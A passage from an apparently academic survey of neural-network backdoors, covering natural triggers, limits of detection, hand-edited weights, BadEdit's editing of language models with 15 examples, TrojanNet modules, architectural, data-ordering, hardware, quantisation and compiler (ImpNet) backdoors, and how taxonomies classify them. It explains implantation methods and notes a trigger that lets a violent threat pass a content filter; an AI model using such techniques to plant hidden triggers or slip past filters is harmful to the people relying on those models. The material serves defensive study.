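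Natural triggers also depend less on the individual model than Gao and colleagues suggest. Tao and colleagues constructed four triggers using three networks and tried them on five others with different designs. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, although one filter-like trigger worked only about half the time on three of the networks. They conclude that the dataset is the main cause, and suspect that the networks all learn the same misleading low-level features from it, which would make many natural backdoors shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

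### Ordinary objects as triggers

*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses "natural backdoor" in a different sense, for attacks whose trigger is an object that already appears in the photographs. For example, if some pictures of tables also show a pencil, an attacker can relabel those pictures "chair" and train a network to call any table with a pencil on it a chair.

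"Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets" aims to make attacks that use everyday objects as triggers easier to study. Taking suitable photographs is slow, and an earlier dataset of about 3,000 images took months to put together. The paper instead searches ImageNet and Open Images, which labels every object in each picture. It builds a graph linking kinds of object that appear in the same photographs, and looks for well-connected objects to use as triggers. For each trigger, it then chooses classes that often appear with it but rarely with each other. Jeans, for instance, could serve as a trigger for guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and five other classes.

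On Open Images, networks trained without relabelling scored 79% on clean images and never gave the attacker's answer on images with the trigger. When relabelled images made up 20% of the training set, clean accuracy fell to 72% and the trigger worked 68% of the time. Without the step that avoids overlapping classes, those figures were 58% and 63%.

The 0% baseline shows that these backdoors were implanted. Jeans had no such effect until somebody changed the labels, so only the object is natural. These planted triggers also worked less often than the natural patches that Tao and colleagues found. The datasets and triggers differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result is another reason not to infer a backdoor's origin from its success rate.

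How well a trigger evades detectors is also a poor guide to whether somebody planted it. STRIP, a defence that mixes each input with clean images and flags it if the network's answer hardly changes, did badly against both planted and natural triggers. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, it identified only 4% of the images poisoned with a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues tested it against natural patches and found that it kept the share of missed inputs below 20% for only 3 of 20 networks.

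Wenger and colleagues left out triggers such as hands and eyes because these might appear in a picture by accident. An attacker who chose one would cause frequent errors in ordinary use, and the backdoor would look much like a shortcut from the outside.

### Why a trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without making assumptions. Their argument is about finding poisoned examples in a training set, and it runs roughly as follows:

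1. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether an image contains cat ears. "Contains a red square" is also a feature, so every trigger corresponds to one.
2. To pick out altered examples as outliers, a defender needs to know what unaltered data look like. Statisticians who study contaminated data often assume a known shape, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
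3. An attacker can use a feature that is already present but rare. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the correct label "cat" in place. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to pictures from other classes.
4. Some features work as triggers without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers push other animals towards "deer" on CIFAR-10.
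5. A training set full of cats in hats could therefore come from an attacker or from people who like dressing up their cats. A method that sees only the training set has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

The examples are weaker than the argument. The hats are only somewhat realistic, as Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge, and a person might notice them. A network that answers "tennis ball" for a picture containing one isn't clearly mistaken. Antlers do indicate deer, so they aren't strictly a shortcut, although a network that labels a horse with pasted-on antlers as a deer is still wrong. But the conclusion only requires that an attacker could produce data that might also have arisen without an attack, which seems hard to deny.

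A defender with evidence from outside the training set, such as an older copy of the data or a record of who submitted each picture, could tell a planted backdoor from one that nobody planted.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal statistical definition of detection. Under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every attack without assuming something about the attacker or the data. This result is compatible with the guarantee from Christiano and colleagues, which assumes a randomly drawn trigger and a simple enough class of functions.

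Existing defences make assumptions too, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network, which an attacker who knows the defence can prevent. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Another assumes that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, which can be false in clean-label attacks, where every poisoned image keeps a label that looks correct. Defences with mathematical guarantees assume that the network can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter, but real datasets contain many rare features that matter.

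### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The output here measures how strongly the network favours the label given in the dataset. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such example:

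$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose $p$ training examples contain the trigger $\phi_p$, and the defender trains many networks, each on a random share $\alpha$ of the data. The assumption is that for some $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that appears in $p$ examples.

They justify this assumption by arguing that a successful attack needs a strong trigger. A network trained without the poisoned examples does not respond to the trigger, and one trained with all $p$ of them does, so the output has to rise steeply somewhere between $0$ and $p$ poisoned examples. If another feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature instead.

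However, a steep rise somewhere doesn't mean a steep rise at $\alpha p$, as one of their own experiments shows. The attacker had poisoned 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (5%). A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of these, enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that one more example made no difference. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with a score of only 60.9, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 poisoned images, the score rose to 99.3. They diagnosed the problem by looking at the images they knew were poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

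For each attack, the detector trains 100,000 networks on random parts of the dataset and estimates how each training image affects the answer on every other. It then searches for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, removes the 10% of images that score highest, and trains a new network on the rest. (In the experiment with the 5% problem, it removed 20%.)

The researchers tried this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, four of them with clean-label attacks. Before the defence, the networks classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly. Afterwards, they classified 83.1% to 85.1% correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight cases and reduced clean accuracy by less in all eight. But against one clean-label attack,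 its accuracy on triggered images was only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new detector.

These results support the assumption for attacks on small images, but they required a very large amount of computation. The hat attack was not among the eight. The detector also removes a fixed share of images whether or not anybody has tampered with the data, so on a clean dataset it would discard ordinary examples that share a strong feature.

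### Origin or behaviour

Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors to flaws in ordinary software. An attacker can exploit a programmer's mistake just as well as a deliberate hole, so they think the definition of a backdoor should cover both natural and planted ones. This is the right approach for an operator deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, because a misread stop sign is equally dangerous whether or not someone planted the backdoor.

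Natural backdoors are awkward to classify by the attacker's capability because nobody implanted them, so there is no implantation stage or access to training data to record. Li and colleagues list three situations in which backdoor threats arise: using somebody else's dataset, computing platform or model. A company that collects its own data and trains its own model on its own machines is in none of these situations, yet its model could still have natural backdoors.

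Somebody still has to find and use the trigger, and a taxonomy can classify that attacker by capability. The attacker in Tao and colleagues' study needs a copy of the model and a few sample inputs. Since triggers often transfer between networks, another model trained on the same public dataset might work instead. The attacker also has to get the trigger into an input, for example by sticking it to a road sign. A taxonomy that separates implantation from activation can leave implantation blank for a natural backdoor and still describe its activation.

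A backdoor's origin matters more once somebody has found it. If an attacker poisoned the data, retraining on a clean copy should remove the backdoor, and the owner should check everything else from the same source. If the backdoor is natural, the clean data probably caused it, and retraining in the same way is likely to bring it back. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate and then briefly retrains the network, hardly affected natural backdoors. Retraining one network against natural patches worked better, cutting their success rate from 95.0% to 26.9% while lowering clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

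The two views also differ on what counts as a detector's mistake. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which natural backdoors led scanners to report clean models as backdoored. These reports are false alarms if the scanner is meant to find tampering, but correct if it is meant to find exploitable triggers.

It therefore makes sense to record behaviour and origin separately, and to allow "unknown" as an origin. Testing a model can show that a trigger works, but it usually can't show who put it there. Even the 56 models in Tao and colleagues' study count as clean because they came from sources such as the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

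Classifying backdoors by whether someone tampered with the data can still miss an attacker. Suppose the curator of a road-sign dataset notices that yellow stickers predict speed-limit signs, says nothing, and publishes the data unchanged in order to exploit the shortcut later. This is a natural backdoor by origin, because nobody altered the data.

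## Poisoned data versus direct changes to the model

Someone who wants a network to misread stop signs that have a yellow sticker could add mislabelled photographs to a dataset and wait for a victim to train on it, or could change the weights of a trained network. Li and colleagues first divide attacks this way in their survey. Poisoning-based attacks implant the backdoor by adding or altering training examples. Non-poisoning-based attacks don't rely directly on poisoned data, and the survey divides them into those that change the network's weights and those that change its structure.

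The division between poisoning and non-poisoning attacks partly reflects the history of the field. Poisoning already had a large literature with many subdivisions when other techniques appeared, so those techniques were grouped together as "non-poisoning" attacks. The division also had a practical use, because cleaning the dataset can't remove a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights after training.

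Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the goal of implanting a backdoor is "orthogonal" to the method of poisoning. Training on poisoned examples is one way to change a network's weights, but an attacker who has the network can also edit them directly. If separating poisoning from direct changes is useful, an attack's class should indicate whether the training data contain traces of it, roughly how much effort it took, and how freely the attacker could choose the trigger.

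### Editing weights by hand

Hong and colleagues start from a trained image classifier and a few images similar to its training data. For the layers that make the final decision, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Switch off one neuron at a time and measure accuracy on about 100 clean images. Any neuron the classifier can do without is a candidate.
2. Compare each candidate's output on clean and triggered images, and keep the 3–10% of neurons in each layer where the two differ most.
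3. Increase the weights leading into these neurons until their outputs on clean and triggered images hardly overlap.
4. Adjust a constant in each neuron so that it outputs about zero on clean images. Later training on clean images then barely changes the edited weights.
5. Increase the weights that lead from these neurons to the target class.

Many image classifiers also have earlier layers of filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image. The attacker can replace a few of these filters with copies of the trigger.

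On four image datasets, the edited networks classified at least 96% of triggered images as the attacker intended and lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy. The edits took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for a large face-recognition network. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, editing succeeded every time with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result.

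However, editing the network did not always let the attacker choose the trigger freely. Hong and colleagues had to adjust the trigger pattern to suit the CIFAR-10 and face-recognition networks. Patterns in the corners of the image did not affect the face-recognition network, because no faces had appeared there in its training images.

The evidence on whether these backdoors survive fine-tuning is mixed. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for five epochs (passes through the data) on clean images from the same task, and the triggers still worked 88% to 100% of the time. But in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a German road-sign network on Belgian signs, and a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch. The change of dataset may explain the difference. The second team's handcrafted backdoors were also weaker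 to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best one still classified 19.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 10.1% for BadNets.

### Editing a language model

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the survey's) applies direct editing to language models. It adapts a technique that corrects single facts in a model, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without retraining it.

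The technique treats a weight matrix $W$ inside the model as a memory. A key $k$ represents a piece of text, and the matrix returns a value $v = Wk$ that steers the model towards a particular continuation. The attacker looks for a change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K - V\| + \|(W+\Delta)K_b - V_b\|.$$

The first term keeps the model's existing keys $K$ attached to their values $V$. The second attaches the trigger's keys $K_b$ to values $V_b$ that make the attacker's answer likely. The trigger needs several keys because the model represents it differently in different sentences. Minimising both terms directly is very hard, so BadEdit calculates one edit for the triggered texts and another for their clean versions, then adds the two edits.

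The attacker needs only 15 example texts. For a sentiment classifier, the researchers inserted the rare string "tq" into each one and changed the answer to "negative". They tested the method on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on a poisoned version of the full dataset:

| | Fine-tuning on poisoned data | BadEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 67,349 | 15 |
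| Time | 7,780 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Parameters changed | 1.5 billion | 31 million |
| Attack success rate | 99.3% | 100% |
| Exact answers on an unrelated question set (44.5% before the attack) | 31.6% | 44.3% |

Editing saves time mainly because it uses fewer examples. Fine-tuning on 15 examples took 200 seconds, not much longer than BadEdit, but the trigger worked only 73.7% of the time and the model still lost a quarter of its score on the unrelated questions. The main advantage of editing is that it can implant a reliable backdoor with 15 examples and without this damage.

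After fine-tuning on the full clean dataset, the backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered inputs in GPT2-XL and 89% in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Both models are small by current standards.

BadEdit shows that a "non-poisoning" attack can still use poisoned examples. Its 15 texts contain triggers and false answers, like those in a poisoned dataset. But the attacker uses them to calculate an edit to the model instead of training on them, and the victim never receives them.

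### Adding a module

An attacker can also leave every existing weight alone and attach something new to the network. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, built a module of 32 neurons called TrojanNet, which reads a 4×4 patch of the image. Each trigger is a pattern of 5 dark and 11 bright pixels, so there are 4,368 possible triggers. The researchers trained the module to recognise these patterns and to output zeros for everything else, including random patches of ordinary photographs. They then combined its output with that of the original network:

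$$y = \alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{origin}}, \qquad 0.5 < \alpha < 1.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7. If the module detects a trigger with full confidence, it gives the target class a score of 0.7, and the original network can give any other class at most 0.3. If there is no trigger, the first term is zero and the original network's top-scoring class is still the prediction. A final rescaling step keeps the scores on clean images from being suspiciously low.

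The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images without reducing clean accuracy. It could also give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own trigger. In preliminary tests by Tang and colleagues, planting that many backdoors through data poisoning made the backdoors less reliable and harmed the network's normal performance.

Tang and colleagues call TrojanNet "training-free", which is true of the target network, since the attacker needs neither its training data nor the computing power to retrain it. But the researchers did train the module, using triggers and answers they chose. TrojanNet is therefore another attack that uses specially prepared examples without poisoning the victim's dataset.

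Li and colleagues also list a different attack called TrojanNet, by Guo and colleagues, among the attacks that change a model's weights. Its backdoor activates when someone rearranges the weights in a secret order.

### Architectural backdoors and retraining

The attacks described so far all store at least part of the backdoor in trained weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues asked whether a network's design alone could contain a backdoor. In their scenario, an attacker publishes code for a network, and a user copies the design, discards any weights that came with it and trains from scratch.

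In their example, the attacker adds a connection from the original image to a layer near the end of the network. This connection contains a detector with no adjustable weights:

$$A = \mathrm{avgpool}\left[(e^{\beta x}-\delta)^{p}\right] \cdot \mathrm{avgpool}\left[(e^{-\beta x}-\delta)^{p}\right].$$

Here $x$ is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and avgpool averages over a 3×3 region. The constants $\beta$, $\delta$ and $p$ are fixed in the code. A simpler version of the attack uses $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $p = 10$. With these values, a white pixel contributes about 224 to the first average and a black pixel about 0.01. In the second average, these contributions are swapped. The product of the two averages is therefore large only if the region contains both black and white pixels, as a small checkerboard does. On most images the product is close to zero and the network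 trains normally. When the trigger is present, the detector adds such large numbers to the layer that they outweigh everything else.

The researchers tested this by giving a backdoored design to a simulated user, who trained it from scratch 50 times on photographs of 12 celebrities. After retraining, networks that had contained BadNets or handcrafted backdoors responded to the trigger no more than clean networks did. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of random guessing. One network identified everyone as Will Smith whenever the checkerboard trigger was present. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell only modestly.

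The attacker had not chosen Will Smith as the wrong answer. The design treats all output classes alike, so the wrong answer depends on weights that the attacker can't predict. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say that a targeted attack would need either several triggers or a design that connects to the classes in different ways.

Some architectural backdoors do not survive retraining. If the path from the trigger to the output contains adjustable weights, retraining can change those weights to cancel the trigger's effect. When the researchers used an automated search to design backdoored networks, fine-tuning removed the backdoors within a few epochs, except for those that responded to pixel values no real image could contain.

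A reviewer can look for a direct connection from the input to the end of a network, but it may be hard to find. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added backdoor. It also reports that the study's backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after all the weights were reset and the network was retrained on clean ImageNet data, while the success rate of BadNets fell below 2% in the same test. An attacker can also spread a backdoor across several layers so that no single part looks suspicious, or use a compromised compiler to add it after training.

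There is little evidence that anyone has used architectural backdoors in a real attack. An automated scanner has flagged suspicious structures in models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, including a file called SoccerTwos. Childress and colleagues treat these as suspected rather than confirmed backdoors, because nobody has publicly shown that a trigger can activate them.

Architectural backdoors and Tang and colleagues' module both change a network's structure, but retraining from scratch should disable only the module. The module recognises its triggers with trained weights, which are lost when a user resets every weight in the network. If a taxonomy groups these attacks only by their changes to structure, a defender can't use the class to predict whether retraining will help.

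### Choosing genuine data with a harmful effect

Networks usually learn from small groups of examples called batches. After each batch, the training program calculates a gradient, which it uses to adjust each weight to reduce the error on those examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) implant a backdoor by choosing which genuine examples go into a batch.

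The attacker first prepares a batch $\hat{X}$ of images with triggers and false labels, but never gives it to the victim's network. Instead, they calculate the gradient this batch would produce and look for a batch $X_i$ of untouched training examples with a similar one:

$$\min_{X_i \subset X}\; \left\|\nabla_\theta \hat{L}(\hat{X},\theta) - \nabla_\theta \hat{L}(X_i,\theta)\right\|^p.$$

Here $X$ is the genuine dataset, $\theta$ is the network's current weights, and $\hat{L}$ is the average loss on a batch. Trying 300 random batches and keeping the closest match worked well enough. The network then adjusts its weights roughly as it would have on the poisoned images, even though every image and label it receives is genuine.

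On CIFAR-10, the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. With a flag-like pattern across the whole image, an attacker who could read the network's weights succeeded 91% of the time, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across target classes. An attacker who had to use a substitute network succeeded 68% of the time, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Ordinary poisoning succeeded more than 99% of the time. With a trigger made of nine white lines, the two attackers succeeded at best only 34% and 18% of the time, compared with 11% for an unattacked network.

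The paper describes this as changing the order of the data, but the backdoor attack may also repeat some examples and leave others out.

Li and colleagues place the attack under clean-label poisoning, which makes sense because the labels are correct and the victim's own training implants the backdoor. But Li and colleagues define a poisoned sample as a modified training sample, and in this attack the attacker modifies none. Bober-Irizar and colleagues put attacks on data sampling in a separate category.

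The poisoning label is also misleading about who could carry out the attack. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the attacker has infiltrated the software or storage that supplies data during training, so contributing images to a public dataset wouldn't be enough. The victim could inspect every image in the dataset and find nothing wrong. To detect the attack, they would need a record of which batches the network received.

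### Disturbing the training hardware

*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who watches the training data pass through the network and causes faults in the hardware that processes it, for instance with voltage glitches. The attacker changes neither the dataset nor the choice of batches.

The attack targets neurons that use the ReLU activation function, which outputs $\max\{0, x\}$. During training, the attacker injects faults that force some of these neurons to output zero whenever the network processes an image from the target class, so the network learns to associate those zeros with that class. After training, the attacker computes an image that makes the same neurons output zero without any injected fault, and the network assigns it to the target class.

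On MNIST, between 60% and 100% of these "fooling inputs" worked, even when the attacker disturbed as few as 25 neurons, and accuracy on ordinary digits stayed high.

In FooBaR, the attacker corrupts temporary values during training, and the victim's training program turns these errors into lasting weights. The attack counts as non-poisoning because the attacker doesn't touch the data, but it fits neither of that class's subdivisions, which cover edits to the finished weights and edits to the network's structure. Tampering with the code that calculates the loss also makes the victim's training implant the backdoor, whereas flipping bits in the memory of a deployed model changes its stored weights directly.

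The term "hardware attack" describes only the tool used in FooBaR, and Breier and colleagues note that software could cause the same errors. They also say the attack has no trigger in the usual sense, since the attacker starts from any picture and calculates a new input. This input resembles an adversarial example, except that it exploits a weakness the attacker created during training.

### Publishing a model trained on poisoned data

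Suppose an attacker trains a network on poisoned images of road signs and publishes only the finished weights. Li and colleagues would call this a poisoning attack because the attacker created the backdoor by poisoning the training data. Researchers who focus on what the victim receives often call it a weight attack. The BadEdit paper, for example, uses "weight poisoning" for attacks that fine-tune a model on poisoned data.

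In the same survey, Childress and colleagues first present BadNets as a typical data-poisoning attack, then call it a "weight backdoor" when they compare how well different backdoors survive retraining. Each description is reasonable in its context, since poisoned data created the backdoor and resetting the weights removes it.

Taxonomies also differ on where to place attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send weight updates to a central server. Li and colleagues' survey discusses these attacks in its chapter on poisoning. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts them under model modification because a malicious participant sends the server a harmful update. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both categories in a single entry called "Poison AI Model".

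Someone who downloads a backdoored model has no dataset to clean, so at first it makes little difference to them whether the attacker trained the model on poisoned data or edited it by hand. The technique still affects what kind of backdoor is possible, because Kaneko's argument against cryptographic backdoors covers only models trained on poisoned data.

### What changes, and whose training implants it

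Most of these disagreements disappear if a classification records what the attacker alters and, separately, whether the victim's own training implants the backdoor. Training that the victim outsources to the attacker doesn't count as the victim's own.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Does the victim's own training implant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Training examples | Yes |
| Data ordering | Which genuine examples enter each batch | Yes |
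| FooBaR | Temporary values during training | Yes |
| Published model trained on poisoned data | Examples in the attacker's own training run | No |
| Handcrafted weights, BadEdit | Finished weights | No |
| TrojanNet module | Structure, with weights trained in advance | No |
| Architectural backdoor | Structure alone | No, the design already contains it |

The original division between poisoned data and direct changes to the model works well for a poisoned public dataset and a hand-edited model, which leave evidence in different places. A victim can find altered examples in their data only when the dataset was poisoned. Data ordering and FooBaR leave evidence in the training process, and with a published model the evidence is in the model itself. Abbasi and colleagues say that attacks on a model's parameters may leave no clear signature in the training data, and the same is true of some attacks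 that depend on the victim's training.

Whether an attack poisons data or changes the model directly is a poor indicator of how much computing the attacker needs. BadEdit takes two minutes, compared with more than two hours for fine-tuning, but this only saves time for an attacker who would otherwise do the training. When an attacker poisons a public dataset, the victim supplies the computing power for training.

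Control over the trigger also depends more on the particular technique than on whether the attacker poisons the data or changes the model directly. Tang and colleagues could assign thousands of ready-made triggers to whichever classes they liked, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. BadNets falls between these two because its attacker can choose both the sticker and the answer but has to rely on training to connect them.

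## Classification by stage of development and deployment

Classifying attacks by what the attacker alters does not show when the alteration happens. An attacker might edit a network's weights before the victim downloads them, or edit them later in the memory of a running server. Gao and colleagues separate these two cases in their classification of six attack surfaces.

### The six attack surfaces

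| Attack surface | Stage affected | Who acts | What the victim still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | Training, through the software that runs it | Someone who can change a shared library | The data, the network's design and the training run |
| Outsourcing | Training | A provider the victim hires | The network's design, the original data and the final acceptance test |
| Pretrained | Training of a published model, before the victim adapts it | The model's publisher, or someone who alters and republishes it | The data for the new task and how much of the network to retrain |
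| Data collection | Collection and preparation of data | Someone who contributes data or plants it on the web | The choice of data, the design and the training run |
| Collaborative learning | Joint training | One or more participants | How the server combines the updates, but not the participants' data |
| Post-deployment | Use | An intruder on the machine, or a program that shares it | Everything up to deployment, and the security of the machine afterwards |

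In one code-poisoning attack that Gao and colleagues describe, the attacker alters the code that calculates the loss. When the victim trains a network, the code creates triggered examples from the victim's data and adds their loss to the ordinary loss. The network learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor, although the attacker never sees the data or the finished model. Gao and colleagues think code poisoning could reach more victims than any other attack surface.

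In a pretrained attack, the victim usually retrains only the final layers of somebody else's model for their own task. The attacker does not control this retraining and often has to guess what the task will be.

In federated learning, a form of collaborative learning, the server has no access to the participants' data. This protects their privacy but also hides poisoned examples. Gao and colleagues report an experiment in which one malicious participant, contributing to a single round, gave the shared model a backdoor with a 100% success rate. The backdoor then faded as training continued.

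### Stages and relationships

Of these names, only "data collection" and "post-deployment" refer to stages. "Outsourcing" refers to a contract, "collaborative learning" to an arrangement between participants, "pretrained" to what the victim receives, and "code poisoning" to what the attacker alters. An attack can therefore belong to more than one category.

Some attacks fit more than one of Gao and colleagues' categories. Their summary table lists BadNets under both outsourcing and pretrained models, presumably because of its experiment with Swedish signs. Liu and colleagues added a backdoor to a published model and redistributed it. Gao and colleagues put this attack under pretrained models but say it belongs "to some extent" to outsourcing, because the attacker expects victims to use the model as it is. If a victim adapts the model to a new task, the trigger still causes some errors but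 can't produce the attacker's chosen answer.

The backdoored code-completion program described earlier is another example. Gao and colleagues discuss it under outsourcing, but the attacker implanted the backdoor mainly by poisoning training data, which could equally well happen during data collection.

Architectural backdoors, which appeared after the survey, don't fit any of its attack surfaces well. The attacker publishes code, as in code poisoning, but the harmful part is the network's design rather than a library. The "pretrained" category doesn't fit either, because the backdoor doesn't depend on trained weights.

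Mixing stages with relationships is practical because a company knows whether it hired a trainer or downloaded a model, even if it doesn't know when someone tampered with the model. But the label "pretrained" doesn't show whether the attacker trained the model from scratch or altered a clean one shortly before the download.

### Three moments in an attack

Even a taxonomy that used only stages would have to choose between three moments:

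- when the backdoor enters the model or the system around it (implantation)
- when the backdoor becomes functional, so that a trigger would now work
- when a trigger reaches the model and the hidden behaviour occurs (activation).

In BadNets, the backdoor works as soon as the malicious trainer finishes training, and a sticker on a road sign may activate it months later. When the attacker instead poisons a dataset, their work ends before the backdoor exists, because the victim's training implants it. "Data collection" therefore refers to when the attacker acts rather than when the model acquires its backdoor.

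A "latent backdoor", which Gao and colleagues attribute to Yao and colleagues, starts working some time after the attacker implants it. The attacker starts with a face-recognition model and chooses a person it can't yet recognise, such as Elon Musk. They retrain the model with Musk as an extra class and link the trigger to the pattern that his face produces in a layer near the end of the network. They then remove Musk from the output classes and publish the model.

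The trigger can't yet make the model answer "Musk", because that isn't one of the model's possible answers. Suppose Tesla downloads the model and adapts it to recognise its staff, including Musk. Tesla's own training then connects the internal pattern produced by the trigger to his name, and the backdoor starts to work. Whether it works depends on how much of the network Tesla retrains. If the attacker linked the trigger to the 14th of 16 layers and Tesla retrains from the 10th onwards, the attack's success rate drops to almost zero.

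Abbasi and colleagues define the "injection stage" as the point at which the attacker implants the backdoor. They list data poisoning, changes to the model's parameters, and inference-time injection, in which the attacker applies a trigger only while the model is in use. The last category treats activating a backdoor as a way of implanting it. Every attacker who activates a backdoor with a triggered input has to supply that input while the model is in use, so the category can't separate attacks by when the backdoor entered the model.

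Abbasi and colleagues discuss the Input-Aware Dynamic attack, which trains a generator to make a different trigger for each image, under two categories. It appears under data poisoning because training implants the backdoor, and under inference-time injection because the generator produces triggers during use. They also put AnyDoor under inference-time injection. AnyDoor uses a universal image perturbation against models that process several types of input, and they describe this kind of attack as needing no prior access to training. If nobody implanted anything in the model, AnyDoor resembles the universal adversarial patches discussed earlier more than it resembles BadNets.

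The category distinguishes attackers who must compute a new trigger for every input from those who can reuse one, such as a sticker. But this difference concerns how the backdoor is activated, so a taxonomy could record it under activation.

### Backdoors that depend on quantisation

Developers often quantise a model before deployment, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. A simple method rounds every weight $w$ in a layer to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

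$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad w_q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)\Delta.$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step is 0.1. A weight of 0.149 then rounds to 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 rounds to 0.2, although they differ by only 0.002. An attacker who trains the model can look for weights whose rounding errors together produce a backdoor.

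*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) trains a backdoor that stays largely inactive until the model is quantised. It adds a term to the training loss that discourages the full-precision model from giving the attacker's answer to triggered images and encourages the quantised version to give it. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 9% to 29% of images at full precision and on 96% to 100% after 4-bit quantisation, with no loss of clean accuracy. If the triggered images included the target class, a clean network would score about 10%, so some of these models would have shown nothing unusual before quantisation, though a rate of 29% would be more suspicious.

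*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an attack through two widely used tools, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. The attacker publishes a full-precision model that shows no backdoor effect even when the trigger is present. The backdoor becomes active when a user quantizes the model with either tool's default settings.

A later replication obtained similar results with milder compression. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), an ordinary backdoored model and a quantisation-activated one both had a clean accuracy of about 83% at 32 bits. At that precision, the trigger worked 94.9% of the time on the ordinary model, while the other model became vulnerable only at lower precision. At 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time on both.

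In these attacks, the attacker implants the backdoor during training, and an honest user makes it functional by compressing the model. Classifying the attacks under compression would wrongly imply that the user is the attacker. Gao and colleagues' pretrained surface correctly places the attack with the model's supplier, but it doesn't show that the downloaded model doesn't yet respond to its trigger.

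*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QURA, an attack that reverses these roles. The original model is clean, and whoever quantises it is the attacker. QURA selects the weights that most influence the target answer and chooses whether to round each one up or down. In the example above, it might round 0.149 up to 0.2. The attacker doesn't poison any data or interfere with training, so the backdoor is implanted during compression itself. The term "quantisation backdoor" fits both QURA and *Qu-ANTI-zation*, although the attacker is a different party in each.

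Researchers have also moved from image classifiers to large language models. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes attacks in which quantisation alone causes harmful behaviour, without any particular input pattern. The backdoor becomes functional and active at the same moment, and the trigger is a condition of the model rather than a feature of the input. Definitions that require a change from $x$ to a triggered $x'$ would exclude such a model, even though the attacker intended it to behave well before quantisation and badly afterwards.

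### A backdoor added by the compiler

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) alters TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it adds a backdoor to the models it translates into machine code. The training data, the network's design and the trained weights are clean.

ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between occurrences of a common word. One example uses the word "and" seven times, with gaps of up to nine words or word fragments. There are $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, such patterns, and the chosen one doesn't occur in Wikipedia. A filter for harmful content blocked a violent threat in its original wording but accepted a version with the trigger spacing. In images, the trigger consists of tiny colour changes in a 10×10 patch, with $2^{300}$ possible patterns.

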